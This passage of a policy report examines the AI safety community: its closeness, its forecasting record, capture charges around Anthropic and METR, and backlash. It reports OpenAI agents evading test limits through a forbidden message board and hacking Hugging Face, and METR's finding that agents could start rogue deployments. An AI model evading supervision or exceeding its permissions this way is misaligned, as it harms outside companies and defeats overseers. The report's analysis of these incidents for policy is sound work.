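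- online community-building, which draws newcomers in through web forums and career advice;
- forecasting, which puts dates and probabilities on the arrival of powerful AI;
- research papers, which turn the community's worries into technical problems;
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions that funders choose.

A computer science student might join a reading group, follow debates on the forums, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the papers that forum members post. The student could easily think that several sources had confirmed the same idea when most of them belonged to one network. New national programmes gave the same false impression of independent support for population control.

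The study gives good reason to ask where members' evidence comes from, but it does not test whether their beliefs are true. It also cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. Medical students, for example, also learn from mentors, read their own field's journals and compete for its prizes.

### Who works with whom

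In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their main measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

Their other results suggest a milder separation. They could connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But that figure was 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so it mostly reflects a few people writing a great many papers. And 51 per cent of the authors they mapped had work matching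 keywords from both fields.

The conference papers are also an imperfect sample of the AI safety community. Many people study technical safety topics, such as how models handle unfamiliar data, without fearing human extinction. The study leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much of the community's own work appears.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers, many taken directly from safety institutes and AI companies, with those of 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that people already suffer, and the safety papers more with what future systems might do. But both groups of researchers worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. If the two groups really do work separately, their agreement on these points gives a minister stronger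 evidence than agreement within either group, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Likeness of background

Effective altruists, who make up part of the community, tend to be similar in demographics and politics. In a 2024 survey of about 2,000 of them, 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white, 70 per cent leaned left and fewer than 5 per cent leaned right. Their average age was 32. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) repeats most of these figures in an account of American officials' attacks on the movement. The survey's respondents chose to take part, so nobody knows how well they represent effective altruists or the wider AI safety community.

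People with similar backgrounds can still judge a risk correctly. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not depend on the tester's age or politics, and testers who differ in both can repeat the experiment. Background probably has more influence on which dangers people think to test for and how they weigh one harm against another. A team whose members have never lost a job to faulty hiring software may be slow to look for that fault. But recruiting a more varied team would do little to improve its forecasts if the new members all learned the subject from the same forums.

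### Distance from universities

Most academics regarded alignment research as fringe until recently, so the people who cared about it built their own system for training, funding and publishing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers publish first on LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they must win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding mainstream venues: they did not know how to write such papers, they were too busy, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

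Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says the enthusiasm for research into what happens inside AI models is misguided, and blames it on Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. If he is right about the cause, this resembles the experiments in which groups drifted towards an answer their leader had announced early. But Hendrycks runs one of the field's best-known organisations and made this criticism openly, which would be hard to do in a closed group.

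Transformer also quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with claims made fifty years ago that apes had learned language. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers, and warn of an "ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'". The researchers quoted take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it. Coefficient Giving, the community's largest donor, is Transformer's main funder, so it helped to pay for this criticism.

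Researchers in the field defend their speed. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish online first, but they don't justify doing without outside checks, because another team can try to repeat a result after it appears.

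Independent checks of alignment research seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed remaining risks or uncertainty. The sample was tiny and coded by one person, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing an independent check runs from zero to 28 per cent. Navaie did not code ordinary AI papers for comparison, so the pilot does not show that alignment research is worse than the rest of the field.

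Navaie argues that AI safety research should meet a higher standard than most AI research. Most AI research has to show what a system can do on average, whereas safety research has to show what a system will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Navaie therefore proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification. Because full openness could help attackers or expose trade secrets, the code sets out four levels of disclosure. Navaie accepts that a laboratory that adopted strict rules alone might fall behind its rivals, so conferences or funders would probably have to require the code. It would make claims easier to check, but no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe.

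### The forecasting tournament

Forecasts test judgement more directly than publishing habits do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Roughly half were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related subjects. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them to teammates and revised them, and could win money for accuracy and persuasion.

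Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's summary of the AI results, gives the median forecasts:

| Event by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive ("extinction") | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists put the chance of extinction about eight times higher. Differences over how soon powerful AI would arrive explain only part of this gap. In a later survey, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human workers cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, still a sixfold gap.

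Four months of argument changed hardly anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that both sides were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were, which is worryingly similar to Janis's illusion of unanimity.

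The tournament's experts were not representative of specialists in general. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quote the full report as saying that 42 per cent of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. They also note that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts' estimate of extinction risk therefore partly reflects what the AI safety community already believed.

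Estimates of small probabilities are sensitive to how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in a million") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts are probably less affected by the format, but nobody has measured how much less.

For some decisions, the disagreement may not matter. When the organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, each gave AI the largest share. A minister deciding whether to fund an AI institute could follow either group's advice and reach the same answer, but the two groups' advice would lead to different answers on whether to halt AI development.

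### What happened next

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
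| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists did better on all four questions. On each one, they gave the actual outcome about 2 to 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on the general progress of language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that, perhaps not much stronger than a single question would give.

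On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. The specialists' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also less accurate on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power. The AI specialists may have understood their subject better, or specialists may expect a lot from whatever technology they study, in which case the AI specialists were lucky that AI advanced so much.

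Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was also not associated with any particular view of long-term risk. The specialists' better record on AI progress is therefore a reason to listen to them about what AI will soon be able to do, but it is very little evidence of whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is closer to the truth.

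Another survey, run by the AI Digest, comes closer to testing the AI safety community itself. Around the start of 2025, 421 people made predictions about AI progress that year. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. Three-quarters of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how accurate their predictions were.

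The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where their median forecast was 40 per cent and the best score was 40.7 per cent. They slightly overestimated progress on one coding test and underestimated it on tests of computer use and hacking. Their hacking forecast was 62 per cent, and the best score was 82 per cent. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from medium to high, which it did. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the total was $30.4 billion.

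People who habitually exaggerate AI would have erred in the other direction. The respondents did, however, overestimate public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament had also overestimated how many people shared their fears. A community that overestimates how worried voters are may be badly surprised by opposition.

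### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 4 per cent a year. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month.

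Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two sets of ratings, collected nine months apart, of AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Both groups also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours, succeeding 80% of the time. A model had reached three hours and six minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

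The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the latest risk estimates, from May and June. If AI improves slowly until 2030, the median expert sees a 2 per cent chance that it will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. If AI quickly comes to match the best people at mental and physical work, the median estimate is 10 per cent. These estimates can't be compared directly with the 12 per cent from 2022, because the panel is different and the new ones depend on particular rates of progress.

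Superforecasters are more sceptical than experts about larger AI disasters, but they think smaller ones are more likely than experts do. They give a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent among experts and 35 per cent among the public.

### Old warnings and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits on a test by communicating through a message board they were not supposed to use. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the British House of Commons' science committee, describes the breach and asks the AI minister what the government has learned from it.

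People in AI safety had warned of this kind of failure for at least a decade. As Roytburg and Miller recount, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed five technical problems, including harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their goals, and the difficulty of supervising systems that people cannot watch closely. Paul Christiano, who later worked at the US centre, co-wrote it. The breach fits two of the problems well, since the agents harmed an outside company and slipped past their supervisors. But the paper gave no dates or probabilities, so it deserves credit for identifying the right problems early but does not count as a forecast that came true.

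The breach is weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. An agent might break out of a test because it seeks power, or only because breaking out is the quickest way to finish its task, and Onwurah's letter does not establish which happened here. An incident also favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent could have expected such a breach almost as confidently as someone who puts it at 3 per cent.

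| Warning or forecast | Could events test it by 2026? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Systems will cause side effects and evade supervision (2016) | Partly, as it had no date or probability | The Hugging Face breach fits |
| Specialists' forecasts of AI test scores (2022) | Yes | Too low, but closer than the superforecasters' |
| Survey forecasts of AI test scores (2025) | Yes | Mostly close |
| OpenAI will probably not raise its chemical and biological rating (2025) | Yes | Wrong |
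| Two per cent of Americans will name technology as the top problem (2025) | Yes | Much too high |
| Any superintelligence built with current methods will destroy humanity | No | Untested |
| AI will kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone, by 2100 | No | Untested |

Some people on both sides have tried to make the untested claims easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, something members of a closed group rarely agree to do.

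Such questions are useful only if the answers become public. Onwurah also asked in her letter what rules require companies to report incidents like the one in July, and whether the minister thought them adequate. If a company can keep an escape secret, neither ministers nor forecasters will know that a prediction has come true.

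## Capture: whose interests the experts serve

Forecasting records can show whether experts judge a danger well, but not whose interests their advice serves. Capture is the bending of public policy towards the interests or outlook of a regulated industry or another organised group. Critics of the AI safety community use the word for three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

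### Three kinds of capture

Material capture works through money, jobs or access. In 1971 the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Even without a bribe, an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it, and so does a testing body that needs the company's permission to see its models.

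Cultural capture works through shared outlook and friendship. The law professor James Kwak used the term to explain why American bank regulators were so lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as similar to themselves, people whose success or intellect they admire, and people they know socially. Regulators influenced in this way sincerely believe that the policies they support are good for the public, so investigating their motives would reveal nothing wrong.

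Capture by a cause occurs when a movement gains control of an agency and uses it for purposes that legislators and ministers did not set. Reimert Ravenholt's population office at USAID came close to this, because his allies could protect him from his superiors. An agency has not been captured if politicians knowingly hire people with a cause and limit their powers.

| Kind of capture | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
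|---|---|---|
| Material | Decisions shift in a company's favour because of a payment, a job offer or a threat to end access | An official later works for the company |
| Cultural | Officials accept arguments from friends that they would reject from strangers | Officials and company staff have friends in common |
| By a cause | The agency serves the movement against its mandate, and ministers cannot stop it | Officials believe in the agency's lawful mission |

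A critic also has to show that policy is worse for the public than it would otherwise have been. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, but the limits still protected the ozone layer.

### The charge against the AI safety community

The most persuasive version of the capture charge is that safety experts in government may serve the leading AI companies while believing that they are restraining them. These companies and the safety community share founders, funders, staff and social circles, and strict rules can favour large companies over small ones.

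Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how to audit AI systems, has argued that requiring developers to have a government licence may keep out competitors, because the leading companies can afford to comply. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Sacks's accusation is harder to prove than Raji's argument because it concerns intent rather than the effects of a policy.

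The ties are real for at least some companies. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano later led model testing at the US centre. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until he decided the seat conflicted with that work.

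These connections are much closer with Anthropic than with Meta or Nvidia. If they shaped policy, it would probably favour Anthropic over its rivals rather than benefit the whole industry.

Whether strict rules favour large companies depends on how legislators write them. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in testing and legal fees. That is 0.05 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells $20 billion, but half of annual sales for a start-up that sells $20 million. If the law exempts companies with annual sales under $500 million, the start-up pays nothing, and a company just above the threshold pays about 2 per cent of its sales.

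California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI that Anthropic supported, applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Dario Amodei cited this exemption for smaller developers in his reply to Sacks. It answers the claim about start-ups well, because a company that wanted to keep them out would have preferred a law without the exemption. Anthropic could still benefit in other ways, such as by winning customers through a reputation for responsibility.

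The large companies have also fought safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which AI safety groups had sponsored. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got some of the changes it wanted and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

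If strict rules reliably helped the leading companies, they should have welcomed SB 1047. Anthropic's position is harder to interpret, because a company might prefer moderate rules to strict ones or none whether it was worried about AI's risks or pursuing its own commercial interests. Its political spending is ambiguous for the same reason. In July 2026, Anthropic announced a second $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, and said that the group could not use either donation to influence elections (Anthropic 2026).

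The last step in the argument is that safety experts in government have produced policy that favours these companies. Biden's executive order, which RAND staff helped to draft, is the best-documented case of the community's influence. Its reporting rules for models applied only above a threshold of computing power that no publicly known model had then reached, so they burdened the leading developers rather than small ones. Limits on selling chips to China fit the argument better, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But they also reduce Nvidia's sales, and security hawks wanted them too.

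### The dispute over METR

The argument about shared circles became more pressing in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to doing so at once, named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. METR, the non-profit that grew out of Christiano's testing project, also works with the British institute and advises the European AI Office, so doubts about its independence also apply to evidence that governments use.

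SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR lacks the legal authority that bank supervisors have, so Anthropic can tell its staff to leave. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. SE Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

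*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives had similar doubts. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials replied more generally that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to testing models. These points explain why the ties exist but do not reduce their influence.

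#### The money

The financial accusations are more serious and have less support. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock. Bass also claimed that the evaluator METR depended on the stock's growth and was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll".

The couple did invest in Anthropic. According to a New York Times report, partly reproduced in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), they moved their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman would not identify the non-profit. Bass may be right that it is Good Ventures, and American private foundations have to list their investments in public tax returns, but neither the stake's location nor the $7.7 billion figure is established.

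The claim about the payroll conflicts with METR's published account of its funding. METR says it has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. SE Gyges objects that tokens are worth cash. That is true, but an evaluator has to run the models somehow, and losing access would probably hurt METR more than having to pay.

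METR's list of donors, which is incomplete, includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. It does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Anthropic named Schmidt, Tallinn and Moskovitz as investors in its first funding round in 2021. SE Gyges adds that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but admits having no proof.

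Anthropic does not pay METR, but some of METR's money comes from people who invested in Anthropic. How much this matters depends on what those people want. If Bass's figure is right, a report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent would cost the holder $77 million, probably more than METR spends in a year. But Moskovitz says that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic should slow down, which someone protecting a share price would be unlikely to say. There is no public evidence that a donor has tried to change one of METR's findings.

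#### The record

In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was low. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies had affected its process, but stood by its conclusions. One was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission.

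Criticism from a friendly evaluator can be stronger evidence than criticism from a neutral one, while its reassurance is weaker. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous. A neutral evaluator gives a warning about 80 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. A friendly evaluator gives the company the benefit of the doubt, and so warns about only 50 per cent of dangerous models and 1 per cent of safe ones. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

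| Evaluator | Chance that the model is dangerous after reassurance | Chance that it is dangerous after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 80% |
| Friendly | 11% | 93% |

If METR is too friendly to Anthropic, a minister should take METR's warnings about the company seriously but look for a second opinion when METR finds little wrong.

Bass would draw a different conclusion, because he thinks alarm about AI makes Anthropic's products look powerful and helps the company obtain favourable rules. On that view, both warnings and reassurance from METR help Anthropic. But if every possible finding counts as evidence of capture, the findings cannot be used to test whether METR is captured. A better test would compare how METR treats similar evidence from Anthropic and from companies to which it has fewer ties.

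#### What the evaluators can publish

Anthropic began giving METR this access in October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team had six members and that the company could not veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic could, however, remove confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redacted material could speed up other AI developers.

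METR had kept the right to disclose redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silence, but outsiders still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR's closeness to Anthropic therefore matters more than it would if other researchers could repeat the analysis.

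A commercial firm might have fewer friends at Anthropic but a stronger financial motive to please it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. METR is better protected than Accenture against material capture, but probably less protected against cultural capture.

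In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the wider group of evaluators is independent enough. He traces how staff and money move between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and an oil-funded charity stood between them and their inspectors. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

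Many reasonable outsiders would. Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that donors have given their shares to charity or that former employees have sold theirs, and says he objects to the structure, whatever individuals intend. His point about public trust is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the assessments are wrong. Excluding everyone with such ties would also remove many of the people able to do the work.

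### Officials who moved to AI companies

Several people who shaped government policy on AI have gone on to work for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, became Anthropic's head of national security policy. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the AI Safety Institute, became an adviser to Anthropic, though his role excludes advice on specific British policies. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, also joined the company.

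Moves like these are weak evidence of material capture. The prospect of a company job may make officials lenient, but it may also encourage them to write demanding rules, because companies will then pay more for people who understand those rules. Kelly and Chhabra left when the presidency changed hands. Under Kelly, the US centre signed testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which does not suggest special treatment for her future employer. But the agreements were voluntary, and a centre that relies on companies' goodwill has reason to avoid offending any of them. Former officials also bring contacts and knowledge of government, which can help a company even if they did it no favours in office.

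Matt Clifford's case was more serious because he planned to hold a public post and a company job at the same time. Clifford wrote the British government's AI action plan and had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, since 2022. In early September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, and he planned to remain ARIA's chair. The Stack reported that he would lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America.

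On 4 September Chi Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest", in the same House of Commons letter in which she asked about the Hugging Face breach. She noted that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford withdraw from particular decisions.

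Anthropic had said that there was no conflict. ARIA also had a commercial licence from Anthropic, The Next Web reported in *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The company said that ARIA's executives had handled the licence discussions behind an "ethical wall", and that Clifford had neither taken part in them nor seen them. Even if that separation had worked perfectly, it would not have addressed Onwurah's broader concern, because a chair learns about many projects that a company might find useful.

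Clifford resigned on 7 September so that the new job would not become "a distraction" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor (Figueiredo, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, 2026). Also on 7 September, another Commons committee wrote to the business secretary to raise concerns about the reported decision to let him keep both roles (House of Commons, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

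Onwurah's letter identified a conflict of interest, a situation that could distort Clifford's judgement, but did not allege that he had favoured Anthropic. Clifford is also not a typical member of the AI safety community. His background is in technology investment, and Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* notes that his action plan led to a £500 million fund for British AI. Officials can have the same conflict whether or not they fear a catastrophe.

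### The complaint that the community is too mild

Other critics think closeness to companies makes safety experts ask for too little. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has "grown too close to AI companies" and is too willing to hand the future to AI. The complaint also comes from within AI safety. Dan Hendrycks has written in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

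Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the complaint from outside the community. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced the demanding methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones, and that fear of losing a race with China has led them to accept more risk, especially in military uses. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

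In the 2022 forecasts, the specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. Spread evenly over 78 years, that comes to about 385 expected deaths a year per million people, nearly four times Starr's limit. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to about 49, which is within the limit. A specialist who believes the higher figure and applies the standard for reactors should therefore regard AI development as unacceptably dangerous.

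Safety researchers who work at the companies usually answer that if they stopped, less careful developers would carry on. That may be true, but the belief is convenient for people whose friendships and salaries depend on continuing, and cultural capture would produce it whether or not it was true. Khlaaf and West weaken their case by treating companies and safety organisations as largely one group. Some people in AI safety want a complete halt, and safety groups sponsored the California bill that most of the leading companies opposed.

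Financial ties may soon grow stronger. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. Non-profits are already preparing to expand. Groups that hope for this money may avoid campaigns that would hurt Anthropic, even if no donor asks them to. But thousands of employees with different opinions will not all give to the same causes, and some may fund criticism of the company.

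Some critics think the community is too strict, and others think it is too mild. Both could be right if its members favoured rules that were hard on newcomers and easy on the leading companies. The policies it is known to have influenced are not hard on newcomers, but many have been easy on the leading companies, which have mostly been required to report on their work and asked to accept voluntary tests. But the community did not always choose the mild option, as Jeff Alstott's licensing plan shows.

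## Backlash: when experts in office provoke organised opposition

An unproven accusation of capture can still do damage. If enough politicians suspect that a small group has gained too much power, they may attack people and programmes that had little to do with the original complaint.

### What counts as a backlash

*Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (Patashnik, 2022) defines a policy backlash as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted change in policy. Voters, protesters, organised groups or politicians may lead it. A backlash can be healthy when it punishes politicians for ignoring the public, but it can also make them abandon good projects or weaken basic rights. Fear of a backlash can be enough to make governments timid.

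In *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik traces backlash to policies that overreach or impose losses. SoRelle (2025), reviewing the book, explains that in Patashnik's theory opponents need the means to organise and an opportunity to act, as well as a motive. The American system offers many opportunities, because a group that fails to persuade one set of policymakers can turn to another.

SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition includes much of ordinary politics, such as an interest group defending its resources. She suggests reserving the word "backlash" for groups that fear a loss of status. But that would exclude companies that tried to destroy an agency purely to protect their profits. For experts considering taking office, what their opponents want to undo matters more than their motives. In this section, "backlash" therefore means organised opposition, provoked by a policy or by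 those who made it, that seeks to undo more than the measure in dispute.

| | Who takes part | What they want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | Anyone | A different policy | A supporter of AI regulation who dislikes one proposal |
| Swing in public mood | Many people, without organisation | More or less government in general | Americans' growing distrust of government in the 1970s |
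| Lobbying campaign | Those who stand to lose | To weaken or stop one measure | Funeral directors fighting a rule on prices |
| Backlash | A coalition, often with several grievances | To discredit or remove the people, powers or institutions behind the measure | Congress's attempt to strip the Federal Trade Commission of its powers |

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is an example of ordinary disagreement. Karpf agrees with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry, and Amodei in particular, decide how fast AI development should go. He wants stronger public control over AI, an aim that doesn't threaten the people who work on AI safety.

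Opposition can shift from one category to another. A company may begin by lobbying against one rule, find that public opinion has moved in its favour, and end up trying to close the agency.

Patashnik counted 1,932 New York Times articles on domestic policy that used the word "backlash" between 1960 and 2019. The number peaked at 171 in 1964, when nearly all the conflict was about civil rights. A second wave reached 102 in 2017 and covered many more subjects, including health care, trade and immigration. The count depends on one newspaper's vocabulary, so part of the rise may only reflect journalists using the word more readily. Patashnik's case studies support a more useful finding, that backlashes are "rarely wholly organic or completely contrived".

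### Ralph Nader's allies take office

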